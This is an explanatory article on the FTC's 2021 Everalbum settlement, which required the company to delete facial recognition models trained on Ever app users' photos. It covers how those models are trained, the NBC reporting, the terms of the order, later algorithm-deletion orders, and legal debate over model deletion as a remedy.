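# The FTC's 2021 Everalbum Settlement and the Deletion of Its Facial Recognition Models

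## How photos from the Ever app were used to build facial recognition, and what the FTC charged

In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, Inc., a San Francisco company that had used photos from its consumer storage app, Ever, to develop facial recognition software. The settlement became final on 7 May 2021 and required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos.

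Everalbum offered the Ever app from 2015 until September 2020, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. The company also sold facial recognition to other businesses under the Ever AI brand until August 2019, when it changed the brand to Paravision, as Biometric Update reported in *Ever AI rebrands as Paravision and tops NIST facial biometrics 1:1 leaderboard*. The company itself took the name Paravision, Inc. in September 2021.

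### How a facial recognition model learns from photos

Modern facial recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and compares the lists. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes two stages. At enrolment, the system computes a compact template from a picture of a known person and stores it. At recognition, it computes the same kind of template from a new picture, scores how similar the two templates are, and uses the score to accept or reject a match. The system may check one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks, or search a gallery of stored templates to identify an unknown face.

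The model is the program that computes the embedding. It contains a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which are set during training. Training requires many photos of faces, each labelled with whose face it is, as *SASMU* (2023), a paper on synthetic training faces, explains. The training software runs a batch of photos through the model, measures how well the resulting embeddings separate one person from another, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The aim, as set out in *FaceNet* (2015), is for photos of the same person to give embeddings that are close together, whatever the lighting or angle, and for photos of different people to give embeddings that are far apart.

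*Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025) gives a common version of the mathematics. The model, with weights ω, turns a photo I into an embedding x = f_ω(I). The software scales every embedding to the same length, so only its direction matters. The similarity of two photos is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, each person in the collection also has their own direction. A formula called the loss gives each photo a penalty that falls as its embedding turns towards that person's direction and away from everyone else's. The paper uses a widely adopted loss, CosFace, which subtracts a fixed margin from the score for the correct person. A photo that is only just closer to the right person than to the wrong one therefore still gets a substantial penalty,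 so training continues to pull each person's embeddings into a tight cluster.

Once training ends, the model no longer needs the photos. It consists of weights, and every photo in the collection has had some effect on them. Deleting a photo from a server, or the embedding that the software computed from it, doesn't change these weights. In discussing European data protection law, Zakharov likewise distinguishes removing a person's data from removing its influence on the model's weights. The most reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model from the start without the data. Zakharov describes this as the gold standard, but impractical for large models because of the computing it takes.

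The weights of a good embedding model also let it match two photos of a person whose face was never in its training collection, as Zakharov points out. Family photos therefore had commercial value for Everalbum beyond the app, because a model trained on Ever customers' faces could be used to recognise other people, for instance at the entrance to an office.

### From photo storage to Ever AI

Kim and colleagues note that the accuracy of such models depends heavily on large and varied training collections. One widely used research collection, VGGFace2, holds 3.31 million images of 9,131 people. Everalbum had a far larger collection from its Ever app, which let people upload photos and videos from their phones, computers and services such as Facebook and Dropbox, and sorted them into albums.

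The app was free, with some small paid features, and the company also sold printed photo books. Doug Aley joined the company in 2016 and later became chief executive. He told Olivia Solon and Cyrus Farivar, for NBC News' *Millions of people uploaded photos to the Ever app* (2019), that around the end of 2016 he and other company leaders concluded that the app "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business" and decided to explore facial recognition.

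In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called "Friends", which grouped a user's photos by the faces in them. Users could tag those people with a name or an alias, such as "Jane" or "Mom". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the feature at first used publicly available face recognition technology, but the company soon began to develop its own. The tags were useful for this because they showed which faces belonged to the same person, information that a training collection needs and an ordinary photo library lacks.

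Everalbum launched Ever AI on 20 September 2017. VentureBeat (2017) described tools, built on more than 12 billion photos from 11 million customers, that let other companies verify and identify faces and estimate age, gender and emotion. Aley, then chief revenue officer, told VentureBeat that the data would stay with the company but would "train phenomenal models". The link between the app and the enterprise product was therefore reported in the business press about twenty months before it became a controversy.

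On the same day, the company announced that it had raised $16 million. The original text of the NBC report, which Euronews carried as Solon and Farivar's *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, dated the investment to the end of 2017 and presented it as a financial benefit of the shift to facial recognition. On 10 May 2019, NBC News corrected the date to 2016, before the shift. The accounts are compatible if the company closed the round in 2016 and waited until the launch of Ever AI to announce it. In that case, the $16 million is poor evidence that investors were paying for facial recognition.

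### The NBC News report and the company's reply

On 9 May 2019, Solon and Farivar reported that Everalbum was using customers' photos to train facial recognition, which it offered to private companies, police forces and the military. They also reported that customers could find almost no sign of this in the app or on its website. In its earlier privacy policy, Everalbum explained that facial recognition helped to organise and share files. The only hint of another purpose was a line stating that the company might use customers' files to "help improve and train our products".

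On 15 April 2019, a week after NBC News first contacted the company, Everalbum added a statement that some of the technologies might be used in separate products for enterprise customers, including face recognition, but that users' files and personal information would not. Aley told NBC News that other recent stories, not its enquiry, had prompted the change.

The company was much more open with business customers. In news releases, Ever AI advertised a private and growing collection of 13 billion photos and videos, which Aley confirmed to NBC News came from users of the app. On its website, Ever AI promised military clients that the technology could "enhance surveillance capabilities" and offered police a way to identify faces in body-camera recordings and live video. But at the time of the report, it had no police, military or national security customers. Its contracts were all with private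 companies, including SoftBank Robotics, which makes a customer service robot called Pepper.

NBC News spoke to seven Ever users, most of whom had not known their photos were being used to develop facial recognition. Sarah Puchinsky-Roxey, a photographer from California, said her account held pictures of her children and of friends who had never consented to this use. Mariah Hall, a student who had stored photos with Ever for five years, called the practice "a huge invasion of privacy". Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, argued that a line in a privacy policy of about 2,500 words could not amount to real consent. *Cloud Storage App ‘Ever’ Has Been Weaponising Peoples’ Photos*, by the campaign group Privacy International, discusses the friends and relatives in the pictures, who had never signed up to Ever and so would not have been reached by even a perfectly clear policy.

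Aley defended the company, saying that its privacy policy was clear and free of legalese and that he had heard no complaints. He said users who objected had always been able to leave, or to stay and opt out of having their photos used to train models. He also stressed that the photos never left the company. He told The Register for *Photo 'memories' storage biz Ever uses family snaps to train facial recognition* (2019) that enterprise customers received neither users' images nor any mathematical representation of them.

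The FTC later agreed that Everalbum had not shared users' photos or personal information with its enterprise customers. But NBC News had objected to the company's use of those photos to train the facial recognition model that the customers licensed.

Aley's statements on that question are hard to reconcile. He told NBC News that a system trained on many millions of faces would be more accurate, and that the company's large stock of images had been incredibly valuable in developing facial recognition. But CNET's *Ever app trained facial recognition tech on users’ photos, report says* cites an email in which he called the NBC report inaccurate and denied that the company used images from the app to train facial recognition for Ever AI.

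### The consent pop-ups

Aley's claim that users had always had a choice also conflicts with the FTC's account. When Everalbum launched "Friends" in February 2017, it switched face recognition on for every user of the mobile app and provided no way to switch it off. (NBC News had described face tagging as an opt-in feature.)

In May 2018 the company began showing a pop-up message to users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union. The message said that Ever used facial recognition "to automatically create albums of you and your friends" and asked whether the user wanted this. Face recognition stayed off until the user clicked "Yes", and a new setting let these users change their minds later. Other users did not get the message or the setting until April 2019. The three states had passed laws on facial recognition or biometric identifiers, and Rohit Chopra, then one of the FTC's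 five commissioners, gave this as the reason their residents received greater care (*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2021).

About 300,000 users made a choice when they saw the pop-up, and roughly 25% of them turned face recognition off. The FTC cited this figure as a sign that consumers care about the technology. It covers only the users who answered, out of approximately 12 million people worldwide who had installed the app. Those users were also answering a question about albums. The pop-up did not mention training models or selling them to other companies, as NBC News observed at the time.

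### The four training datasets

The FTC alleged that Everalbum compiled four datasets between September 2017 and August 2019 to develop its own face recognition. Each combined facial images from Ever users' photos with images from publicly available collections. Computer scripts selected the Ever images, excluding faces that were blurry, too small, duplicated or from deactivated accounts. They kept a face only if there were enough images of the same tagged person. For three of the datasets, they also excluded faces that the company's software classified as belonging to children under thirteen.

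Apart from these shared rules, the datasets differed in whose photos the company excluded. It used IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, to estimate where users lived.

| Date | Ever users whose photos Everalbum excluded | What became of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | No further exclusions alleged | Everalbum tested it and discarded it |
| April 2018 | Users it believed to live in the United States or the European Union | Everalbum tested it and discarded it |
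| June 2018 | Users it believed to live in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union | Everalbum submitted it to NIST for accuracy testing |
| August 2019 | Users who had neither turned on the face recognition setting nor clicked "Yes" on the pop-up | Everalbum used it in the Ever app and in Paravision's products |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures the accuracy of companies' face recognition algorithms on images the companies have not seen. A good result is valuable in marketing, and Ever AI publicised its ranking, as Biometric Update reported in *Ever AI touts position as Western alternative for AI face recognition*.

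The table and the history of the pop-ups together show that the 2017 and 2018 datasets used photos from users who could not turn off face recognition while they kept using the mobile app. Everalbum first restricted a dataset to people who had given some form of consent in August 2019, three months after the NBC report, and those people had agreed only to the automatic creation of albums.

The FTC alleged that "millions of facial images" were used, far fewer than the press had reported. NBC News wrote that billions of images were used to train the algorithm, and Biometric Update's *Ever AI raises $16M* had given a figure of the same order of magnitude in 2017. The larger figure probably describes the whole library, while the smaller one counts only the images the scripts selected. Millions of faces would still be comparable to a major research collection such as VGGFace2.

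NBC News described a system that learned continuously, each time users enabled facial recognition to group their photos, whereas the FTC described four separate rounds of development. The FTC's account is more specific, and the agency had investigated the company. By May 2019 Everalbum had built three models with Ever photos, which is hard to reconcile with Aley's denial to CNET, but the FTC alleged commercial use only for the August 2019 model. It remains unclear exactly what Ever AI's customers were using when the NBC report appeared.

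### The FTC's powers and the two counts

The FTC enforces US competition and consumer protection law, and its five commissioners vote on its cases. The agency was long independent of the White House, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove a commissioner for policy reasons (ABC News, *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing*, 2026).

The FTC's authority in this case came from Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Section 5(a) is not specific to privacy, but a company can violate it by misleading consumers about what it does with their data, so the FTC built its case on Everalbum's statements to its users. Section 5 does not allow the FTC to seek civil penalties for a first offence, as the FTC (2021) explained in a letter to the World Privacy Forum, which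 had criticised the absence of a fine.

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a lower standard than proof. The commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2021 to issue the complaint and accept the proposed settlement, and the FTC later announced a 4–0 vote to make it final. The settlement was a consent order, a binding order that a company accepts without a trial. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

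Count I concerned users' control over face recognition. In July 2018 Everalbum posted a help article, "What is Face Recognition?", which told users that by having the feature turned on they were "letting us know" that the company could use the face embeddings of people in their photos. The FTC alleged that this implied Everalbum would not use face recognition unless the user enabled it. This was false until April 2019 for users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union, because the feature was on by default and they had no setting to turn it off.

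Count II concerned the deletion of users' photos and videos. Users who deactivated their accounts saw a warning that they would permanently lose access to their photos, followed by a second message with a button marked "DELETE". The company also told several customers that deactivation would permanently delete everything in their accounts, and its privacy policy promised to try to delete information as soon as possible on request. The FTC alleged that, until at least October 2019, Everalbum indefinitely kept all the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. About 36,000 users had done so since January 2017. In October 2019 the company began deleting material from accounts that had been deactivated for more than three months.

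Neither count alleged that Everalbum broke the law by training models on its customers' photos, or relied on the privacy policy's line about training, which had been central to the NBC report.

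## What the order required, and the orders before and after it

The order required Everalbum to delete the models it had trained on customers' photos, along with some of the photos and face embeddings, although neither charge concerned that training.

### How the settlement became final

The FTC announced the proposed settlement on 11 January 2021. The public could comment until 24 February, according to the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021). By signing the settlement, Everalbum gave up any right to challenge the order in court. It also promised to follow the terms from the day it signed, although it could face civil penalties only for breaches after the order became final.

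The FTC received two comments that addressed the settlement, and both writers broadly supported it. The World Privacy Forum wanted wider definitions, a fine and publication of the company's compliance report. David Valentine, of Florida, objected to an exemption for products offered only abroad. The commission left the order unchanged but promised the World Privacy Forum that it would publish the compliance report, with any trade secrets removed, because the public had shown so much interest in the deletion requirement. The agency announced the final settlement on 7 May 2021.

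Everalbum paid no fine. Once the order was final, each violation could cost the company up to $43,280, as the FTC noted in January. The agency urged Congress to allow penalties for first offences too. In a statement printed with the Federal Register notice, Chopra held the commission partly responsible for the lack of a fine. He pointed out that the commissioners had never restated their past decisions on deceptive data practices as a formal rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act. Such a rule would have let them seek penalties the first time a company broke it.

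The order lasts 20 years, until May 2041, or longer if the government sues the company in federal court for violating it. It also binds Everalbum's successors, so changing its name to Paravision, Inc. did not affect the company's duties.

### What Everalbum had to delete

The deadlines ran from the day the FTC issued the order. *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, a draft paper on model deletion (Hutson and Winters, 2022), gives that date as 6 May 2021, the day before the announcement.

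Everalbum had 30 days, until 5 June, to delete all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their Ever accounts. This addressed the charge that the company had kept these files after promising to delete them. The requirement did not cover users who had never asked to deactivate, although the app had closed the year before.

Everalbum had 90 days, until 4 August, to delete the face embeddings it had made from the photos of users who had not given express consent for this. Under the clause, consent counted if the user gave it at any time before the deadline, so the company could keep the embeddings of users who had agreed and had three months to ask the others.

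The same 90-day deadline applied to "Affected Work Product", the order's term for every model or algorithm that Everalbum had built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information from people who used the Ever mobile app. The order's definition of biometric information included ordinary images of a person's face, so the clause covered any model trained on users' photos, even if those photos were only a small part of the training collection. It applied even if the users had consented, because the definition contains no exception for consent.

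The missing exception mattered for the August 2019 model, which was used in Paravision's products, because the Ever photos used to train it came only from users who had opted in to face recognition. If opting in counted as express consent, the company could keep those users' face embeddings, but it still had to delete the model trained partly on their photos. A summary in the National Law Review limited the requirement to models developed from photos "without explicit consent", but the order does not contain those words. If it did, Everalbum could have argued that it was entitled to keep its commercial model.

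The FTC did not explain in the order why Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who had consented but had to delete the models. One likely reason is that those users had agreed to the use of their photos only for albums, not for training a commercial product.

The order does not define "model", "algorithm" or "developed", which left some questions about its scope. It clearly covers a model whose weights came from training on Ever photos. On an ordinary reading, it also covers a newer model that started from those weights, since Everalbum would have developed it "in part" with the photos. It is less clear whether the order covers a model trained from scratch on other images by engineers who had learned from the Ever photos which designs and settings worked best. The order also has no separate provision on copies of the software that customers had already installed.

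Everalbum could keep material if a government agency asked for it, or if a law, a court order or the rules on evidence in a lawsuit required it. The company then had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and why, and delete the material within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended. Litigation was a realistic reason for delay. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that a proposed class action had accused the company of violating Illinois's biometric privacy law, but that the parties settled on 1 February 2021.

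For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written confirmation, sworn under penalty of perjury. The company also had to submit a compliance report after one year and keep the records needed to show compliance. FTC staff could require further sworn reports and documents within ten days, interview willing employees, and pose as customers or suppliers. The order did not require an outside audit or a technical test of the company's remaining software.

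### Consent for future training

The order allowed Everalbum to keep developing facial recognition but set conditions on its use of biometric information from users of its consumer software. Before using this information to create embeddings, or to train or alter a face recognition model, the company had to clearly tell users every intended purpose and any planned sharing. It had to make this disclosure outside the privacy policy and terms of use, and then obtain express consent. Neither the line in Ever's old policy about helping to "improve and train our products" nor the pop-up about albums would have met this standard.

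The order requires consent from the user who supplied the photo, but not from the friends and relatives who appear in it, whom Privacy International had been concerned about. Ever had already closed, so the requirement's practical effect also depended on whether the company launched another consumer product. If Paravision trained its models on images from other sources, this part of the order would not require it to get anyone's consent.

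The rule exempts products offered only to users outside the United States, which Valentine considered unfair to those users. The FTC (2021) replied that the rule would protect all users of a product offered both in the United States and abroad. It added that a product offered only abroad would still have to comply with local privacy law, and that the company would remain subject to Section 5 because it is American.

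### Google, Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Everalbum had to delete its models but paid no monetary penalty. Chopra called the deletion "an important course correction" from two 2019 settlements, both of which the commission had approved by 3–2 votes. In the first, Google and YouTube paid a civil penalty over illegally obtained data on children but kept the algorithms that the data had improved, according to Chopra's statement in the Federal Register. In the second, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, including through its facial recognition practices, but kept its facial recognition technology.

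But the FTC had already ordered the deletion of algorithms in another 2019 case, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's ruling in that case, Phillips describes how the firm worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher. Kogan's Facebook app offered people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their profile data. He used their answers and their Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that could predict personality from the likes alone, which let him also score the users' friends, who had not taken the survey. The app collected data from at least 250,000 users and 50 million of their friends. It told users it would not take their names or other identifying information, but it recorded their Facebook user IDs.

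In July 2019, according to the FTC, Kogan and Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, agreed to settlements that required them to destroy the data and any work derived from it. According to Phillips's opinion, this included algorithms. The commission accepted the settlements on 24 July, the date of Chopra's dissent from the Facebook settlement. The FTC therefore required the deletion of algorithms in the same month that it let Facebook, a much larger company, keep its technology.

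Cambridge Analytica itself did not settle. It had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commission treated the facts as undisputed and ruled against it. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued on 25 November 2019, gave the firm ten days from the order's effective date to delete the Facebook data and all work product that came from it in whole or in part, "including any algorithms or equations".

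Everalbum was therefore not the first company the FTC ordered to delete its algorithms, as Digiday also pointed out. Singer and Goodyear, of the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, gave a different impression when they wrote that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep the resulting algorithms. They did not mention Cambridge Analytica.

The Everalbum order was new in that it was likely to affect an active business. Everalbum was still selling facial recognition, whereas Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so losing an algorithm could do it little further damage. The Everalbum order also extended algorithm deletion to facial recognition models and introduced the term "Affected Work Product", which the FTC used again in a later case.

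### How the remedy got its name

Disgorgement usually means that a wrongdoer has to give up money it gained illegally. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who became acting chair of the FTC in early 2021, applied the idea to models in a speech on 10 February that year, calling the Everalbum requirement an "innovative disgorgement remedy" (Slaughter, 2021, *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*). She said that the FTC routinely made companies give up what they had earned from deceptively marketed products, and that it should treat algorithms built with unlawfully collected data the same way.

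Slaughter did not use the full phrase "algorithmic disgorgement" in that speech. The law firm Orrick used it nine days later in a summary of her remarks, *FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Sets Sights on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (2021), under the heading "Algorithmic Disgorgement Is Here to Stay". Slaughter and two colleagues then used the phrase in an August 2021 article, *Algorithms and Economic Justice*. They presented algorithmic disgorgement as a remedy the FTC had recently used against Everalbum, and cited the Cambridge Analytica order as another example.

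The name "disgorgement" does not fit perfectly, because an agency can pass disgorged money on to the people who were harmed, but nobody receives a deleted model. Hutson and Winters acknowledge this problem and note that the legal scholar Tiffany Li uses the term "algorithmic destruction" instead.

In the article, Slaughter also gave the legal basis for the remedy, which helps explain how two charges about misleading statements could lead to the deletion of models. She wrote that the FTC may order relief that is "reasonably tailored" to a violation. She cited the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *FTC v. Ruberoid* for the principle that an order can block other routes to the same unlawful goal as well as the one the company took. Phillips had relied on the same principle in the Cambridge Analytica opinion.

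Slaughter also said in her speech that she wanted FTC orders to make companies tell consumers what they had done, as the agency had just required of Flo, a period-tracking app. The Everalbum order did not require the company to tell Ever users that it had trained models on their photos.

### Later orders

By the end of 2023, the FTC had used model deletion in at least three more settlements. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law firm's review of the remedy, lists settlements with WW International and its Kurbo subsidiary, the education technology company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The table compares the Kurbo and Rite Aid orders with the two earlier ones.

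| Order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about the collection of identifying information | Algorithms or equations derived from the Facebook data |
| Everalbum, May 2021 | It misled Ever users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Models or algorithms developed with Ever users' biometric information |
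| WW and Kurbo, March 2022 | They collected children's data without the parental notice and consent that federal law requires | Models or algorithms developed with children's personal information from the Kurbo programme |
| Rite Aid, proposed in December 2023 | It used facial recognition in hundreds of shops without reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches | Data, models or algorithms derived from photos and videos of consumers used in the system |

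All four orders cover algorithms derived even partly from the data. The Kurbo order, which Hutson and Winters quote, closely follows the Everalbum order, with nearly the same definition of Affected Work Product, the same 90-day deadline and the same sworn confirmation. It also treats consent similarly. WW and Kurbo could keep a child's data if a parent later agreed, but the definition of Affected Work Product has no such exception. Unlike Everalbum, they had to pay a civil penalty.

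The Rite Aid case extended model deletion to cover the harmful use of a system as well as the improper collection of data. Slaughter had justified the remedy on the grounds that companies should not profit from illegally collected data, but the FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid used its system. False matches had allegedly led to customers being watched, banned from shops or reported to the police. According to Mintz, this was the first time the FTC had used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

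In July 2023 an associate director of the FTC's privacy division called the remedy a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, Mintz reported. In an August 2026 podcast, legal scholars Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed how it had developed from orders to delete data and models into a possible remedy for a much wider range of harms from AI.

A company could still dispute the FTC's authority to order model deletion. Everalbum, WW and Kurbo, and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica offered no defence, so the FTC did not have to justify the remedy against an opponent in any of these four cases.

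## Three views of model deletion as a remedy

Model deletion has not been tested in a contested case, so commissioners, lawyers and scholars have argued about it mostly in print. Some think it takes away only what a company should never have had. Others accept it in cases like Everalbum's but object that the FTC's usual wording can require a company to destroy a whole model because of a tiny amount of unlawful data. Still others doubt that deletion addresses the harm or affects the company that caused it.

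### Taking away the gain

Chopra wrote in his statement in the Federal Register that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted this with the Google and YouTube settlement, in which the companies, by his analysis, still profited from their conduct after paying the civil penalty. A fine works only if it is high enough, so the agency must estimate how much the company gained from its wrongdoing. Deletion removes the model without requiring that estimate. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* similarly argues that a company that acted improperly and can go on using the resulting model has kept the gains.

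Slaughter's comparison with ill-gotten money suits a free app particularly well. Ever's users paid the company little but supplied photos, and Everalbum's main gain from those photos was its facial recognition software. Slaughter told Digiday in *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* that she wanted remedies that addressed companies' incentives to break the law. If a company collects data to build a model, an order to delete only the data doesn't remove that incentive, because the model has already been built.

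Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts this point, although he is one of the remedy's main critics. He cites the legal scholar Tiffany Li, who uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the lasting effect of deleted data on a model. He adds that a company can use an old model to help train the next one. Li would go further than the FTC and make model deletion an individual right under privacy law, though she warns that it could harm smaller companies and discourage innovation.

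Hutson and Winters make the most forceful case for deletion. They concede some truth in critics' description of it as a blunt hammer, but argue that only a blunt remedy will stop companies from carelessly collecting huge amounts of data. A business that could lose all its AI work over bad data has a strong reason to track where its data came from. They acknowledge that even an outdated privacy policy that doesn't tell users about training could be enough to contaminate a model, and that losing a core model could effectively shut a company down. Critics object most to these consequences, but Hutson and Winters think they make deletion a good deterrent.

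Chopra's reservation was instead about the lack of a penalty in the Everalbum settlement, which he called "unfortunate". Deletion can take away a company's gain, but the company may still think the risk worth taking if it expects to lose only that gain, and only when caught. On this view, the FTC needs fines as well as deletion.

### Wilf-Townsend's case for a limit

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. It applies regardless of how much unlawful data there was, whether that data made the model more valuable, or whether the company knew about the problem.

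He illustrates this with GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that total. If OpenAI had used them unlawfully, the FTC's usual wording would require it to delete the whole model, even though a GPT-4 trained without them could write software or translate documents almost as well.

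Wilf-Townsend argues that the law of disgorgement doesn't support this result. Courts normally order disgorgement of the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must provide evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that amount. Slaughter's comparison is therefore strongest when the unlawful data accounts for most of the model's value.

He thinks this was plausibly true of Everalbum. Its model was a specialised tool, and the other images used to train it came from public collections, so much of its commercial value probably came from the Ever photos. (His reasoning treats those photos as unlawfully obtained, although the August 2019 dataset used only photos from people who had opted in to face recognition.)

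Wilf-Townsend is more worried about future cases, especially private lawsuits. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. The FTC can choose not to seek deletion, as it did in a 2023 case over Amazon's use of children's Alexa recordings, but a private plaintiff has less reason to hold back. Someone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and win a settlement far larger than the harm warrants.

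Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court or agency begin by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise, the court should consider how culpable the company was and compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including to other people who rely on it. It should also consider whether a less drastic order would work. The company might filter the model's outputs, train it further to change its behaviour, or pay a licence fee. It might also try "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, but he notes that current methods remove information imperfectly and can make the model perform worse.

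Even when deletion passes this test, he asks public agencies to take extra care. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can let the company keep the model in return for payment. The FTC could hardly sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so its orders may destroy something useful without compensating anyone.

Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, replies that estimating a model's value could undo one of deletion's main advantages, that nobody has to put a price on the gain or the harm. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do. This is convincing for Shakespeare and GPT-4, but he acknowledges harder cases, such as a general model that a company has adapted with a small, specialised and unlawful dataset.

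### One thousand photos out of ten million

Suppose a company trains a facial recognition model worth $10 million on ten million photos, one thousand of which it obtained unlawfully. If every photo contributed equally to the model's value, the unlawful ones would account for 0.01% of it, or $1,000. An order to delete the model would destroy the full $10 million, which is 10,000 times as much.

Photos don't contribute equally. A thousand photos of people from a group otherwise missing from the collection might improve the model a great deal, while a thousand near-duplicates might add nothing. If the model would be worth 5% less without those photos, the company gained $500,000 from them, and deletion destroys twenty times that amount. Wilf-Townsend cites research on measuring such contributions, including work based on the Shapley value, which averages how much a piece of data improves a model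 when added to different combinations of the other data. Ten million photos have far too many combinations to test, so a court would have to rely on an estimate.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may need to exceed the harm, because some offenders escape. The same reasoning applies to the company's gain. If a company gains $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty of $10,000 cancels out the expected gain. A loss of $10 million would be right only if the chance of being caught were one in 10,000.

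However, the company may lose less than $10 million, because it still has 9,999,000 lawful photos. If it can train a replacement for $200,000, deletion costs it that amount plus any sales it loses in the meantime. This is still at least 200 times the $1,000 gain, but far less than the value of the model. If the company had obtained nine million of the photos unlawfully, the model would be much harder to replace. The penalty therefore grows somewhat with the size of the violation, provided that the company can rebuild. But even a small violation could be very expensive for developers of the largest language models, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

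Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, said in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data* that the settlement left three questions unanswered. They asked whether Everalbum could rebuild its models, whether deletion ended the company's intellectual property rights or only removed a particular piece of software, and whether the requirement extended to models built with data that wasn't biometric. The order answers the first and third questions, since the company may lawfully train new models and the clause on models covers only biometric information. The question about intellectual property is harder, and it affects the cost of rebuilding, because a company that keeps its designs and trade secrets can replace a model more easily than one that has to give them up.

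Emma Elder's *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle* (2022) applies a rule from property law to companies that build models with misappropriated data. Under this rule, if someone knowingly takes another person's property and improves it, the original owner gets the improved property, however much its value has risen. Elder concludes that the companies should give up all intellectual property rights in a model as well as their copy of it, whether or not the data was biometric. Her proposal would make the FTC's remedy harsher. Its main limit is that the rule covers only those who knew they were taking someone else's property.

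Wilf-Townsend draws on the corresponding rules for honest mistakes. A builder who uses someone else's timber by mistake can often keep the building and pay for the timber. Courts usually let a building that extends onto a neighbour's land stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know the building crossed the boundary. The second comparison fits the thousand photos better than Elder's rule does, because nearly all of the model comes from material the company was entitled to use.

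Applied to the thousand photos, the approaches give these results:

| Approach | If the company made an honest mistake | If the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording | It deletes the model | It deletes the model |
| Wilf-Townsend's test | It probably keeps the model, subject to payment or a less drastic order | A court may order deletion after weighing the harm and the alternatives |
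| Elder's rule in *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle* | The rule does not apply | It gives up the model and all intellectual property rights in it |

Concern about severity has also reached the FTC. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was seen as among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported his remark in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* and wrote that the agency might stop using these remedies in privacy cases.

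### Lee's two remedies and the AI supply chain

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that the FTC and others use one name for two remedies. In "data-based" disgorgement, a company must delete a model because of how it obtained the training data. In "use-based" disgorgement, it must delete a model because of the harm the model causes, even if the company built it lawfully.

Lee traces data-based deletion to the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The same principle underlies the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which US courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. Singer and Goodyear compared deletion to this doctrine when they wrote about Everalbum. Lee compares use-based deletion to a product recall, which protects the public from a dangerous product whether or not the manufacturer did anything wrong.

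The appropriate remedy depends on whether the objection is to what a model does or to how the company got its data. Kaminski explains in her review that recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to stopping production and offering refunds, so a regulator can reduce the danger without destroying a useful product. A warning label doesn't address how the data was obtained. Deletion, however, may be unnecessary when the problem is what a model does, or may even miss the model responsible. Rite Aid, for example, had obtained its facial recognition system from another company. The order covered models derived from Rite Aid's own data, and Lee points out that these might not include the one the system ran on.

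Supporters of deletion sometimes conflate deleting a model because it is harmful with deleting it because the company obtained or used data improperly. In the published version of their article, Hutson and Winters write that harmful models "can and should be broken", but their opening examples concern companies that misled users about training or failed to get parents' consent to collect data.

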